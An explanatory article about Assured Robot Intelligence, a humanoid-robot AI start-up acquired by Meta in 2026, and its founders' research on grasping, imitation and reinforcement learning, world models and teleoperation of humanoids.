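# Assured Robot Intelligence: its technology and its founders' robot-learning research

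## What was Assured Robot Intelligence, and what is known of its technology?

Assured Robot Intelligence (ARI) was an American start-up that trained AI models to control humanoid robots, which are shaped roughly like people. Its co-founders Lerrel Pinto and Xiaolong Wang were university professors who studied how robots learn. The company lasted about a year. Meta, the owner of Facebook, bought it on 1 May 2026 and moved its people into Meta Superintelligence Labs, the division that develops Meta's AI models.

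ARI worked on software that decides how a robot moves, but published almost nothing about it. Any account of how the software may have worked has to rely on the founders' university research, much of which is older than the company.

### One year in business

The founders started ARI in the spring of 2025, though accounts differ on the month. A Business Insider report, retold in Humanoid Guide's *Meta humanoid robotics push deepens with ARI AI startup deal*, gives May, when AIX Ventures became the first institutional investor to commit money. FundBat's start-up funding database gives April in its entry *Assured Robot Intelligence*. The team worked in San Diego and New York, according to Quartz's *Meta acquired a humanoid robotics AI startup to bolster its physical AI* (2026). Wang and Pinto held their professorships in those cities. Wang put the staff at about 20.

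It is unclear how much money ARI raised. TechCrunch, in *Meta buys robotics startup to bolster its humanoid AI ambitions*, reported that AIX Ventures invested an undisclosed amount in a seed round, usually a start-up's first substantial outside investment. Chowdhry, in *Assured Robot Intelligence Joins Meta To Help Build The Future Of Humanoid*, wrote that AIX led a syndicate, so other investors probably took part. FundBat lists $63 million in a single round dated 15 September 2025. That figure is best treated as unconfirmed because FundBat cites no announcement or filing for it, and its entry puts the company's headquarters in San Francisco, which doesn't match any of the news reports.

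The price Meta paid is also not public. Bloomberg broke the news on the day the deal closed, in *Meta Acquires Robotics AI Company to Help Build Humanoid Tech* (2026), and reported that the terms were undisclosed. Meta and AIX Ventures both declined to discuss them with Business Insider. All of ARI's staff joined Meta, according to The Decoder's *Meta acquires Assured Robot Intelligence to accelerate humanoid robot push*. Waters (2026), in *Meta Pushes into Physical AI with Acquisition of Robotics AI Startup*, saw the purchase as a way to gain people and expertise more than a finished product. ARI's staff were to work with Meta Robotics Studio, a team Meta set up in 2025 to develop humanoid technology. The studio is part of a wider effort that has since produced a prototype humanoid, according to The Information's *Meta Built Humanoid Prototype With Chinese Startup To Ramp Up Robotics Push*.

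### The founders

Pinto was ARI's chief executive. He earned his first degree at the Indian Institute of Technology in Guwahati and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute. He was then a postdoctoral researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, before joining New York University (NYU), where he runs the General-purpose Robotics and AI Lab. According to The Org's *Lerrel Pinto*, he joined NYU in September 2020 and had earlier been a research intern at OpenAI. His papers won best-paper awards at major robotics conferences in 2016, 2023 and 2024.

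Before ARI, Pinto co-founded Fauna Robotics, which made a child-sized humanoid. He left in 2025, the year ARI began, and Amazon bought Fauna in March 2026. Fauna and ARI were sold within about two months of each other, to two of the largest technology companies. ARI built models, and nothing in the accounts of either sale suggests that its software ran on Fauna's robot.

Wang's academic career was similar to Pinto's. He earned his doctorate at the same Carnegie Mellon institute, held a postdoctoral post at Berkeley, and joined the University of California, San Diego, as an assistant professor in 2020, according to UC San Diego's *Xiaolong Wang*. He announced his tenure on X in May 2025, just as ARI was starting. He and Pinto had already worked together on a 2021 paper with Ilija Radosavovic and Jitendra Malik. *State-Only Imitation Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* dealt with demonstrations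 that record what happened to the hand and the object but not the commands that moved the hand.

Nearly every report of the sale calls Wang a former Nvidia researcher, but none says when he worked there or on what. His NVIDIA Research page, *Xiaolong Wang*, lists 13 papers and a single interest, computer vision. The papers cover topics such as dividing an image into meaningful regions, rebuilding a 3D scene from video, and generating pictures of hands holding objects. None is about controlling a robot, although Wang has also co-written robotics papers with Nvidia staff. The page gives no dates of employment, and at least some of this work overlapped with his university post.

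The founding group also included Xuxin Cheng, whom the news reports don't mention. Cheng earned a master's degree at Carnegie Mellon under Deepak Pathak, worked with Koushil Sreenath at Berkeley, and became Wang's doctoral student in San Diego. Most of Cheng's early papers are about legged robots, starting with a two-legged walker in 2021, followed by four-legged robots that did parkour and then humanoids. In 2026 Cheng became a research scientist at Meta Superintelligence Labs. Five other former members of Wang's group took research jobs there the same year. Some may have come through ARI, or Meta may have hired them separately.

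### Teaching a robot to put away a cup

Descriptions of ARI's work rely on a few terms that a household task can illustrate. Suppose a humanoid has to put a cup in a kitchen cupboard. Cameras in its head supply images. Sensors in its joints supply proprioception, the robot's measurements of its own body, such as the angle of the elbow and how fast the wrist is turning. Proprioception matters most when the hand goes behind the cupboard door and out of the cameras' view. Many times a second, software turns these readings into the next small movement of every joint. Roboticists call this function the policy, and it is usually a neural network. It is written a = π(o), where π is the policy, o is the observation it receives and a is the action it produces.

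The length of the list of numbers in *a* depends on the robot's degrees of freedom, the independent ways it can move, usually one per joint. Placing a cup exactly takes six numbers, three for its position and three for its orientation. An arm with seven joints therefore has one degree of freedom to spare, so it can swing its elbow clear of the cupboard door while the cup stays still. A humanoid with legs, a waist and jointed fingers has several dozen degrees of freedom, and they affect one another. When an arm stretches towards a high shelf, the robot's weight shifts forward, and the robot falls over unless its legs and torso compensate. Whole-body control means coordinating all of these parts at once.

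An engineer could write the policy by hand as a set of rules, but rules that work for one cupboard tend to fail at the next. The alternative is to learn the policy from data. In imitation learning, the policy learns to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. These often come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely, perhaps through a virtual reality headset that tracks the hands. The person puts the cup away a few hundred times while a computer stores each observation with the action the person chose. The simplest version of imitation learning, behaviour cloning, is curve fitting. Training adjusts the network to minimise the squared difference between π(o) and the recorded action, averaged over all recorded moments.

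If the policy makes ten decisions a second during a 20-second job, and each decision carries a 1 per cent chance of a slip, the chance of getting through all 200 decisions without a slip is 0.99 to the power 200, or about 13 per cent. After a slip, the cup may hang at an angle that never occurred in the demonstrations, so the recordings contain no example of how to recover. More demonstrations help, but an hour of teleoperation yields at most an hour of data and ties up both a person and a robot.

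Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrator. The robot makes attempts and receives a numerical reward for the results, such as 1 when the cup stands upright on the shelf and 0 otherwise. Training raises the expected value of the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at successive moments and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99 and ten decisions a second, success after five seconds is worth about 0.6 and success after ten seconds about 0.37, so training favours the quicker route. The drawback is that learning can take a great many attempts, since an untrained robot could flail for days, and would break many cups, before it first placed one on the shelf.

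Researchers therefore often train the policy in a simulation, where thousands of virtual robots can run at the same time. Running that policy on a physical robot is called sim-to-real transfer. This often fails because the simulation is wrong about how slippery the glaze is, how heavy the cup is or how long a motor takes to respond. One common remedy is to vary those quantities at random between simulated attempts, so that the policy learns to handle a range of conditions that should include those in the real kitchen.

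A foundation model is meant to handle far more than cups. It is a single large network that learns from data on many tasks and that engineers can then adapt to particular jobs. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, a white paper from PAISI, a group concerned with the risks of such systems, describes robot foundation models as taking an instruction in ordinary language, such as "tidy the kitchen", and producing the movements to carry it out. According to PAISI, companies have raised more than $18.7 billion to build them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has pointed out that most demonstrations involve extra training on a specific task in a specific setting. A robot that has put away many cups in one kitchen may therefore fail in another. Epoch AI advises assuming that a model's abilities don't transfer to new objects, places or tasks unless someone has shown that they do.

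### Four accounts of what ARI was building

ARI's description of itself was the vaguest. *Meta Acquires Robotics AI Startup As It Makes The Push Into Humanoid* quotes the company as saying its AI would "address critical challenges" in "high-value labor markets". This indicates the kind of customer but not the technology. It suggests paid work requiring some skill, perhaps in factories or laboratories, more than household chores.

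Nick Crance, a partner at AIX Ventures, was more specific, telling Business Insider that ARI focused on high-precision dexterity and manipulation, according to Index.vn's *Meta acquires Assured Robot Intelligence to advance humanoid robotics efforts*. In the cupboard example, that means the fingers and the last few centimetres of movement, where the cup has to clear the edge of the shelf and settle without tipping. As an investor, AIX has reason to flatter ARI. But it had been involved since the founding, and Crance's claim is narrower than a claim of general intelligence, which makes his account more informative than most.

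Meta made two statements about ARI. In one, it described ARI as a company whose work would let robots "understand, predict and adapt to human behaviors". This implies that the hard part is dealing with people near the robot, such as someone who reaches into the cupboard at the same moment. No other party described ARI's work in this way. In the other statement, Meta told TechCrunch what it wanted from its new staff, saying that the team would bring expertise in model design and in "robot control and self-learning to whole-body humanoid control". This expertise fits the founders' academic record at least as well as anything ARI is known to have made. Meta did not define "self-learning". SiliconANGLE, in *Meta acquires robot software startup Assured Robot Intelligence* (2026), took it to mean learning by trial and error, which would make it reinforcement learning.

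In the account most readers saw, ARI was building foundation models so that humanoids could do household chores. TechCrunch and Waters both reported this, but neither gave a source for the chores. That detail may have come from the company, or it may equally have come from Pinto's reputation, since he had talked for years about robots that do chores and look after elderly people, as in MIT Technology Review's profile *Lerrel Pinto*.

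A sufficiently general model would fit all four descriptions, and ARI may have seen it this way. But a team of 20 with a year to work must choose where to start, and the descriptions suggest different starting points. Crance's version starts with the hands, while Meta's second statement is about the entire body. ARI's phrase about labour markets implies that the customer is an employer, while the press version implies a household. eWeek's *Meta Buys Robotics Startup ARI in Push Toward ‘Physical AGI’* (2026) mentions both kitchens and warehouses.

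The best evidence about ARI's method comes from its founders. In the X post announcing the sale, Wang described ARI's mission as "physical AGI", a general-purpose agent able to do physical work, and wrote that progress would come from "learning directly from human experience, not teleoperation alone". For the cup, this would mean learning from records of people putting cups away as well as from a person steering a robot through the job. Pinto had made a similar argument in February 2026, while he was running ARI, in a Rutgers University talk titled "Robot Data is Not Enough Data". According to the Bloustein School's *Guest Speaker Lerrel Pinto* (2026), he called teleoperation data expensive, slow and narrow, and wanted robots to learn from humans, to use touch as well as cameras, and to plan ahead where most now only react. The emphasis on touch is consistent with Crance's remark about dexterity.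 But neither founder described a model that ARI had trained, the data used to train it or how well it worked.

### What ARI made public

SiliconANGLE found no information about the company's software on ARI's single-page website. In their coverage of the sale, Quartz, TechCrunch, SiliconANGLE, eWeek and The Decoder name no customers and mention no ARI model that outsiders could download, no benchmark score and no demonstration of a robot under ARI's control. Wang's announcement referred to "deep customer engagements and real-world deployments", so some robots may well have run ARI's software outside the laboratory. Outsiders cannot judge how much those deployments proved without knowing who the customers were, what the robots did or how often they succeeded.

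Lacking facts, SiliconANGLE guessed that Meta might want people to control robots through its smart glasses. It pointed to a talk in which Wang had presented a system for operating a humanoid through a virtual reality headset, with the robot's cameras turning as the wearer's head turned. The system sounds like Open-TeleVision, which Cheng, Wang and colleagues at the university published in 2024, before ARI existed. The guess also fits poorly with Wang's own post, which describes teleoperation as something to move beyond.

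Research papers might have told more, and here too the trail is thin. A search for the company's name on arXiv, the site where most of the field posts its papers first, turns up none. That is weak evidence, because such a search can miss a name that appears only in the small print under the authors' names. On his home page Wang styles himself "Co-founder, ARI" and lists six robotics papers from 2025, four of them with Cheng. They deal with learning from video that people record from their own point of view, with teleoperation, with dexterous hands and with whole-body control, which is close to a catalogue of everything that anyone has said about ARI. The list does not credit any of them to the company. (The eFlesh touch sensor, which involves Pinto, raises a question of ownership of its own.)

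The work for *Mobile-TeleVision*, one of the six, must predate ARI, because the paper appeared at the 2025 edition of ICRA, a large robotics conference that collects submissions the preceding autumn. Later papers are harder to place, since both professors kept their university posts while the company was running. Jialong Li, a doctoral student of Wang's who wrote *Mobile-TeleVision* with Cheng, lists a second job on a personal page as founding research engineer at a "stealth robotics startup", meaning one that keeps its work quiet. The startup could be ARI, but Li does not name it.

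## How can a robot learn from its own attempts?

ARI's founders have worked on robots that learn by trial and error since 2015. SiliconANGLE assumed this was what Meta meant by the "self-learning" it wanted from ARI's staff. A robot that learns this way needs to choose what to try and find out whether the attempt worked. The founders' approaches to these two problems changed a good deal over eleven years. Their older results come mostly from physical robots and their newest ones from simulation.

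### Fifty thousand grasps

Pinto began with picking up objects from a table. At Carnegie Mellon, he and Abhinav Gupta wanted a neural network that could predict from a picture of an object where a gripper should close on it. Researchers often trained such networks on pictures in which people had marked good places to grasp. In *Supersizing Self-supervision*, Pinto and Gupta (2015) objected that people tend to mark the handle of a cup even though a gripper could hold it in many other places, so an unmarked spot may still be good. The largest such collection also held only about 1,000 images.

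They had a robot label its own data instead. The robot, a two-armed Baxter with a two-fingered gripper, stood at a table with objects scattered on it. Software compared the camera image with the background to find regions containing objects, and picked one at random. The arm moved to 25 centimetres above that region. The software then chose a random point in the region and a random angle for the gripper, which went down, closed and rose 20 centimetres. Force sensors in the gripper showed whether it was holding anything, and the computer recorded a success or a failure. People only switched the robot on and put objects on the table. Baxter worked eight to ten hours a day and made about 50,000 attempts in 700 hours, or about one every 50 seconds.

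Eight per cent of the 40,287 random grasps in the training data succeeded. Each try took 50 seconds, so the robot succeeded about once every ten minutes. The failures were useful too, because each one was firm evidence that a particular grasp didn't work.

The network received a square of the camera image, centred on the grasp point and one and a half times as wide as the gripper. It estimated the chance that a grasp would succeed at each of 18 angles, from 0 to 170 degrees in steps of 10. Each attempt tested one angle, so training adjusted only the output for that angle. To choose a grasp, the robot ran the network on many squares from the image and picked the square and angle with the highest estimate.

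After initial training, Pinto and Gupta used the network to help choose which grasps the robot tried. The network scored 800 squares at 18 angles each, and the robot favoured high-scoring grasps but did not always take the best one. The robot's success rate during collection rose to 38 per cent. The failures at this stage were grasps the network had scored highly, so they were more useful for training than random failures. About 2,000 of the new attempts raised the network's accuracy by a larger amount than 20,000 random ones had.

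In a test on 15 objects not used in training, the finished network correctly predicted the outcome of 79.5 per cent of grasps. Hand-written rules, such as gripping an object across its narrowest side, reached 62 per cent at best. The physical Baxter robot succeeded in 66 per cent of its grasps on new objects and 73 per cent on familiar objects in new positions. It also cleared a pile of ten objects in 26 attempts on average.

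The robot's own experience was only part of the reason for this, because even in this early work, data that no robot had collected made a large difference. Pinto and Gupta started with a network already trained to classify ordinary photographs. When they started from scratch instead, accuracy before the extra rounds of collection was 64.6 per cent rather than 76.9. The benefit of further grasps also shrank after about 20,000.

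### FISH: a minute of demonstrations and twenty minutes of practice

Random attempts were enough for grasping because about one in twelve worked by luck, and the robot could tell immediately whether each had worked. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never flip a bagel, so it would have almost no successes to learn from. By 2023, Pinto's group at NYU was addressing this by showing the robot the task first. In *Teach a Robot to FISH* (Fast Imitation of Skills from Humans), Haldar, Pari and colleagues (2023) recorded one to three demonstrations of each task, about a minute in all. Earlier imitation projects had used 200 or 400 per task.

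FISH first builds a crude base policy from the demonstrations. On two of the three robots in the study, this policy replayed the recorded actions in order. On the third, it searched the demonstrations for the images most like the current one and blended the actions that went with them. Both versions tend to fail when the object is somewhere new.

A neural network then learns to correct the base policy. If the base policy proposes the action a_b, the robot performs

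a = a_b + a_r, where a_r = π_r(z, a_b).

Here z is an encoding of the camera image (a short list of numbers that a neural network computes from it), and π_r is the correction. Reinforcement learning changes only π_r and leaves the base policy fixed, so practice cannot erase what the robot learned from the demonstrations.

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but nobody programmed a test for whether the bagel had turned over. The computer instead compared a video of each attempt with a demonstration. It encoded every frame of both and measured the distance C(t, t′) between frame t of the demonstration and frame t′ of the attempt. It then used optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two distributions with the smallest total distance, to give each pair of frames a weight μ(t, t′) that made the total Σ C(t, t′)μ(t, t′) as small as possible. A smaller total meant a higher reward.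 Because the method can match frames from different moments, a robot that opens a drawer a little more slowly than the person did can still score well.

The network that encodes the frames must stay fixed during practice, or the same video could receive different rewards at different times. When Haldar and colleagues let it change, success at picking up a dollar bill dropped from 80 per cent to zero, although bagel flipping was unaffected. They also limited the robot's exploration. In the bagel task, the correction could move the gripper only up or down, which sped up learning but required a person to know that height was what mattered.

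All nine tasks ran on physical robots: a wheeled Stretch robot, a four-fingered Allegro hand and an xArm, which is a jointed arm with a gripper. No task took more than 20 minutes of practice.

| Robot | Task | Demonstrations | Success of base policy | Success after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch | Open a door | 1 | 20% | 100% |
| Stretch | Open a drawer | 1 | 20% | 100% |
| Stretch | Work a light switch | 1 | 20% | 100% |
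| Allegro hand | Flip a cube | 1 | 10% | 100% |
| Allegro hand | Spin a bottle cap | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| Allegro hand | Pick up a dollar bill | 1 | 20% | 80% |
| xArm | Put a peg in a cup | 3 | 30% | 90% |
| xArm | Flip a bagel | 2 | 30% | 90% |
| xArm | Insert a key | 1 | 30% | 80% |

The average success rate after practice was 93 per cent. An earlier method from Pinto's group, which retrained the whole policy instead of adding a correction, averaged 24 per cent on the same tasks. That gap is too large to be luck, but the individual figures are rough because each Stretch result comes from five trials. A robot with a true success rate of 60 per cent would succeed in all five about once in every 13 sets of trials.

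The robot had also practised in the same scene with the same kind of object, so these figures show how fast a robot can adapt to a task, not how well it would do in an unfamiliar kitchen. When Haldar and colleagues demonstrated a task with one object and let the robot practise on others for five minutes, it succeeded less often the more the new object differed from the original. An arm that could flip a bagel never managed to flip a softer flatbread, and a hand that could pick up a dollar bill failed to pick up a wallet.

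### TD-MPC2: predicting before moving

FISH learns every task separately, so practicing with a bagel doesn't help it with a drawer. Wang's group in San Diego worked on a way to reuse experience across tasks. A robot can learn a world model, which predicts how its surroundings will respond to possible actions, and use it to plan many different tasks. Hansen, Su and Wang (2023) built one of the best-known examples, *TD-MPC2*, by improving a method they had published the year before.

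TD-MPC2 has five parts, all of them neural networks:

- The encoder h turns an observation s into a compact code, z = h(s).
- The dynamics model d predicts the next code after an action, z′ = d(z, a).
- The reward model R(z, a) predicts the immediate reward for that action.
- The value model Q(z, a) estimates the total discounted reward from that point on.
- The policy p(z) suggests a promising action.

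Many other world models predict what the cameras will see next. Predicting images far ahead is hard, and much of the effort goes into details that don't affect the task, such as the pattern on the kitchen wallpaper. TD-MPC2 doesn't predict images, so its code only has to hold what the other parts need to predict rewards.

To decide on a movement, TD-MPC2 encodes the current observation and draws many short sequences of actions at random. Most come from a bell curve with a mean μ and a spread σ for each step, and some come from the policy p. The dynamics model runs through each sequence without moving the robot. For a plan that looks three steps ahead, the score of a sequence is

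score = R(z₀, a₀) + γR(z₁, a₁) + γ²R(z₂, a₂) + γ³Q(z₃, a₃).

For a plan of H steps, the sum has H reward terms and ends with γᴴQ(z_H, a_H). The planner searches for the μ and σ that maximize the expected score. It shifts them towards the best-scoring sequences, draws a new batch and repeats this a fixed number of times. The robot then carries out only the first action, takes a new observation and plans again, starting from the old plan moved along by one step.

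Suppose a robot is holding a cup in front of a cupboard whose door is half open. It earns a small reward for bringing the cup closer to the shelf, and γ is 0.9. The planner is comparing two sequences:

| | Rewards over three steps | Value at the end | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the shelf | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 + 0.36 + 0.243 + 0.729 = 1.83 |
| Around the door | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 | 3 | 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.162 + 2.187 = 2.54 |

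The straight route yields three times as much reward in the first three steps, but it leaves the robot's elbow jammed against the door. The value model assigns that position a low value, so the planner chooses the route around the door. Without that value, it would choose the straight route. The value model therefore lets TD-MPC2 account for later results while planning only a few steps ahead.

Training reduces three errors at the same time. The first is the difference between the predicted code d(z, a) and the code of what the robot observed next. The second is the difference between the predicted reward and the real one. The third is the difference between the value Q(z, a) and r + γQ(z′, p(z′)), the reward just received plus the model's own discounted estimate for the next moment. The encoder could eliminate the first error by giving every observation the same code, but the predictions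 would then be useless. To discourage this, training treats the code of the real next observation as a fixed target and adjusts only the prediction to fit it.

Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 on 104 simulated tasks from four collections. The tasks included making a humanoid walk, making a dog run, and picking up 74 different household objects. TD-MPC2 did better overall than the leading alternatives in each collection. It used the same settings throughout, which is useful because reinforcement learning usually needs careful tuning for every new task.

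They also trained single models to perform 80 tasks. The data came from 240 TD-MPC2 agents that had each learned one task, and included 545 million recorded steps of behaviour ranging from unskilled to expert. The score is an average over tasks, with a maximum of 100.

| Parameters in the model | Training time on one graphics card | Score on 80 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.7 days | 16.0 |
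| 5 million | 4.2 days | 49.5 |
| 19 million | 5.3 days | 57.1 |
| 48 million | 12 days | 68.0 |
| 317 million | 33 days | 70.6 |

Hansen and colleagues saw no sign that the improvement had levelled off, and suggested that the score rises in proportion to the logarithm of the model's size. Their figures fit this poorly at the largest sizes. Going from 5 to 48 million parameters, nearly a tenfold increase, added 18.5 points, but going from 48 to 317 million, more than a sixfold increase, added 2.6. A larger model alone might not have scored much higher with that data.

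### World models on a physical arm

The best evidence that this kind of planning works outside a simulator comes from *Finetuning Offline World Models in the Real World*, another paper by Wang's group. Feng, Hansen and colleagues (2023) ran the original TD-MPC on an xArm that worked from camera images. A robot cannot practise for millions of steps, so they first trained the model on existing recordings from the robot and then let the robot make 20 attempts of its own.

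When a model has been trained on little data, a planner searching for the highest-scoring sequence of actions may choose one that scores highly only because the model is wrong about it. Feng and colleagues therefore trained several value networks and measured how much their estimates disagreed. They subtracted λu from the predicted reward or value at each step, where u is the standard deviation of the networks' estimates and λ sets how heavily disagreement is penalized.

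In the cupboard example, suppose that three value networks agree about everything except the end of the route around the door, where they estimate 0, 3 and 6. The average is still 3, but u is about 2.4. With λ at 1, the value at the end falls to about 0.55 and the route's score to about 0.75. The robot would now choose the straight route, which scores less than the route around the door did before the penalty but is safer. As the robot gathers experience, the networks should come to agree, and the penalty would then shrink automatically.

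After 20 attempts, the robot's success rate had risen from 0 to 50 per cent at picking up an object, and from 11 to 78 per cent on a task in a toy kitchen. A model that started with no recordings was still at zero on every task. When Feng and colleagues put unfamiliar objects around the one the robot had to pick up, its success rate rose from 22 to 67 per cent. But when they changed the colour of the object itself, the robot failed every time, both before and after its 20 attempts.

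These results are much more modest than TD-MPC2's in simulation, covering one arm, three tasks and a few variations. But they show that a world model can learn usefully from few enough attempts for a person to supervise in an afternoon, if the robot has relevant recordings to start from.

### Newt: two hundred tasks at once

TD-MPC2's 80-task models learned from recordings, without practising. In *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2025) asked whether one model, which they called Newt, could practise hundreds of tasks at the same time. The paper first appeared in November 2025, while ARI was in business, but it names only the university as their employer. They published it in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

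Newt keeps TD-MPC2's planner, and its two main additions are written instructions and demonstrations. An instruction such as "Push the soccer ball to the goal location" lets it tell apart tasks that look the same. It also starts with 10 to 40 demonstrations of each task. Hansen and colleagues made these by training a separate TD-MPC2 agent on each task and using its best behaviour. Newt first learns from the demonstrations and then practises all 200 tasks together, while an extra training term keeps its policy close to actions that worked.

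The 200 tasks are all simulated, and many have little to do with robots. They include 27 Atari games and 19 other arcade-style tasks, alongside walking, steering through mazes and handling objects on a table. After 100 million steps of practice, Newt's average score was 0.438 out of 1, better than two widely used reinforcement-learning methods given the same practice. Without the written instructions, it scored 0.371. In three of the ten groups of tasks, including Atari, Newt was often no better than plain behaviour cloning. Hansen and colleagues suspect that these tasks have too little in common for practice at one to help with another.

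The most encouraging result came when Hansen and colleagues gave Newt 20 tasks that it had never practised, some with unfamiliar bodies. After 100,000 steps of practice on each task, it reached an average score of 0.868, against 0.480 for the same model starting from nothing. Experience with other tasks made Newt learn much faster, but it could do little on a new task before practising it, scoring only 0.192.

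Newt also learned little about what the words in its instructions meant, although it had linked the instructions with tasks. When told to push an object whose name had not appeared in its training, it succeeded 0.3 per cent of the time. When the instruction wrongly called the same object a cube, a word from its training, success rose to 21 per cent. For picking up objects, the false name reduced success from 10.5 per cent to zero.

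For most of these tests, the simulator gave Newt exact measurements, such as the position and speed of each object. A robot in a kitchen has to estimate those from its cameras. Adding images to the measurements raised the overall score by only 0.004, although it helped considerably with some object-handling tasks. Newt has no published results on a physical robot. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), TD-MPC2 is among the strongest methods of its type, but reliability in deployment and transfer between tasks are still open problems.

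### When the model's predictions go wrong

A planner needs accurate predictions to choose well. Wang's most recent paper on the subject, *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026), appeared in June 2026, a month after Meta bought ARI. It studied a model that does predict images, with 350 million parameters, trained on 427 hours of video from simulated tasks. Such a model can produce a smooth, convincing video of something that would never happen. Given a maze that was not in its training data, it might draw the player and the goal in the right places but surround them with the walls of another maze. In Pong, a ball that had gone out of play might reappear.

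Hansen and Wang found that these errors were most common in situations that were rare in the training data. They also found ways to detect the errors without knowing the right answer. One way is to have the model turn its predicted code ẑ into an image, encode that image again, and measure how much the code changed, ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖. The code stays nearly the same in familiar situations, so a larger change is a warning that the model has drawn something odd.

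They then used the warning signal to choose the robot's next attempt. The model predicted the results of several courses of action, and the simulated robot carried out the one whose prediction seemed least reliable. On ten new tasks, the model's score rose from 0.276 before any extra data to 0.325 after 50 of these "curious" attempts per task. Fifty attempts by an expert program, or by people playing with a keyboard, brought it to 0.362. Random movement, which Baxter had used for its grasps eleven years earlier, was the least useful kind of experience in this comparison. Fifty random attempts lowered the score to 0.228.

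Hansen and Wang do not know whether their findings hold for physical robots, whose sensors are noisy and often capture only part of the scene.

### The cost of real attempts

The founders did much of this work in simulation, which is much faster than training on a physical robot. At ten decisions a second, a physical robot would need 116 days of nonstop operation to complete Newt's 100 million training steps. In simulation, the training took about 11 days on a single graphics card. The agents that produced Newt's demonstrations needed a billion steps in total, which would take a physical robot more than three years at the same rate.

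Much of a real robot's time also goes to preparing for the next attempt. In a simulator, one command resets everything, but a real bagel has to be put back in position and a real door has to be shut before the robot can try again. Pinto and Gupta avoided most of this by piling many objects on the table, so a dropped object landed among the others and the robot always had something to grasp. This works for grasping but not for a task such as filling a glass, which has to be emptied before each new attempt.

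A robot's attempts can also damage it. A humanoid can break itself by falling, which is one reason humanoids usually learn to balance and walk in simulation. In FISH, the limits on the correction kept the robot out of dangerous positions. Hansen and colleagues warned in their 2023 paper on TD-MPC2 that giving a learned model free control of a physical robot could end in catastrophic failure without separate safety checks.

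Caution and curiosity also lead to opposite choices. Feng and colleagues made their arm avoid actions whose results it could not predict, while Hansen and Wang's simulated robots looked for them. Curiosity is harmless in an arcade game, but it could lead a robot holding a cup above a tiled floor to let go, if that is the action it knows least about. A company that wanted robots to learn on the job would need a way to decide which unpredictable actions are worth trying, and none of these papers offers one.

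The reward may be the hardest part to carry over from the laboratory. In a simulator, a few lines of code can check whether the cup is upright on the shelf, because the program knows where everything is. Outside a simulator, a robot needs another sign of success, and each one the founders tried has a weakness. Baxter's force sensors could detect that it was holding an object but not whether the object was about to slip, and some grasps that counted as successes ended with the object falling out. FISH rewards an attempt for looking like the demonstration, so it struggles when the important detail is tiny. For example, a keyhole takes up so little of the image that a key beside the hole looks almost the same as a key inside it. Haldar and colleagues suggested adding touch sensing to help with this problem.

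A badly chosen reward can also teach the wrong behavior. If the robot earns points for raising the cup to the height of the shelf, it may learn to hold the cup there instead of putting it down. Hansen and colleagues listed alternatives to hand-written rewards, including labels that mark success, human preferences, and corrections from a person who steps in when the robot goes wrong. How to use these to train a model on a large scale was still unsolved when they wrote. Two years later, Newt still learned from rewards that its simulators supplied.

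## How do people teach a robot by remote operation?

A robot that learns from demonstrations doesn't need a reward, because the person controlling it can see whether it has, for example, put a cup on a shelf, and can delete the recording if it hasn't. Pinto's and Wang's groups built at least five systems for recording demonstrations between 2022 and 2024, before ARI existed. *Open-TeleVision* (Cheng, Li et al., 2024) describes the one closest to ARI's work, a system for controlling humanoids.

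### The control loop

The operator wears an Apple Vision Pro, a headset that tracks the positions of the wearer's head, wrists and fingers. A computer converts these positions into target angles for the robot's joints. A two-lens camera on the robot's neck sends back video, and the headset shows one view to each eye so that the operator can judge depth. When the operator looks left, motors in the neck turn the camera left. The loop runs 60 times a second. The system also works over the internet, and one team member controlled a robot in San Diego from Boston, about 3,000 miles away.

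To move an arm, the computer works out where the operator's wrist is relative to the operator's head, and aims for the same position relative to the robot's head. It then uses inverse kinematics to calculate joint angles that would put the robot's hand there. Cheng and colleagues tried this on two humanoids, Unitree's H1 with five-fingered hands and Fourier's GR-1 with simple grippers. Only the arms, hands and necks moved. Later projects such as Mobile-TeleVision and AMO added control of the rest of the body.

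Four graduate students used the H1 to sort cans, fit cans into slots, fold a towel and unload tubes from a box. They succeeded every time when the second lens gave each eye its own view, but with video from only one lens they took 38 to 47 per cent longer on average, and their success at unloading fell to 50 per cent. SiliconANGLE guessed that Meta might want people to control robots through its Ray-Ban Display glasses. Those glasses have a screen in only one lens, so they could not show depth in this way.

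Turning the camera also reduces computation. A fixed camera needs a wide view to cover the whole workspace, and with wide images the trained policy could produce only 42 actions a second. With the narrower view of a moving camera, it produced 83, more than the 60 the robot needed.

### Matching a human hand to a robot hand

The H1's hands have different proportions from a person's and only six motors each, so the robot cannot directly copy the operator's finger joints. Cheng and colleagues instead used a retargeting library from an earlier system that Wang had built with researchers at Nvidia and elsewhere. Qin, Yang and colleagues describe that system in *AnyTeleop*. *TeleDex* (2026) also uses the library, with finger positions from a phone strapped to the operator's arm.

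The library treats retargeting as an optimisation problem. Ding, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Bunny-VisionPro*, another system from Wang's group, write it with the joint limits included:

minimise Σᵢ ‖αvᵢ − fᵢ(q)‖² + β‖q − q′‖², subject to q_min ≤ q ≤ q_max

- vᵢ is an arrow between two points on the operator's hand, such as from the wrist to a fingertip.
- q is the list of robot joint angles that the computer has to choose, and q′ is the list from the moment before.
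- fᵢ(q) is the matching arrow on the robot's hand when its joints are at those angles.
- α scales the operator's hand to the size of the robot's.
- β sets how strongly the computer avoids sudden changes in the joint angles.
- q_min and q_max are the limits of each joint.

Suppose the operator's index fingertip is 18 centimetres from the wrist when the finger is straight, and the robot's is 16. With α at 1, the robot's target is 18 centimetres, but its straight finger reaches only 16. When the operator starts to bend the finger, the robot's finger stays straight until the operator's fingertip is within 16 centimetres of the wrist. With α at 16/18, or about 0.89, both fingers are straight at the same time, and when the operator's fingertip is 9 centimetres from the wrist, the robot's target is 8. The H1's hands were larger than an operator's, so Cheng and colleagues set α to 1.1.

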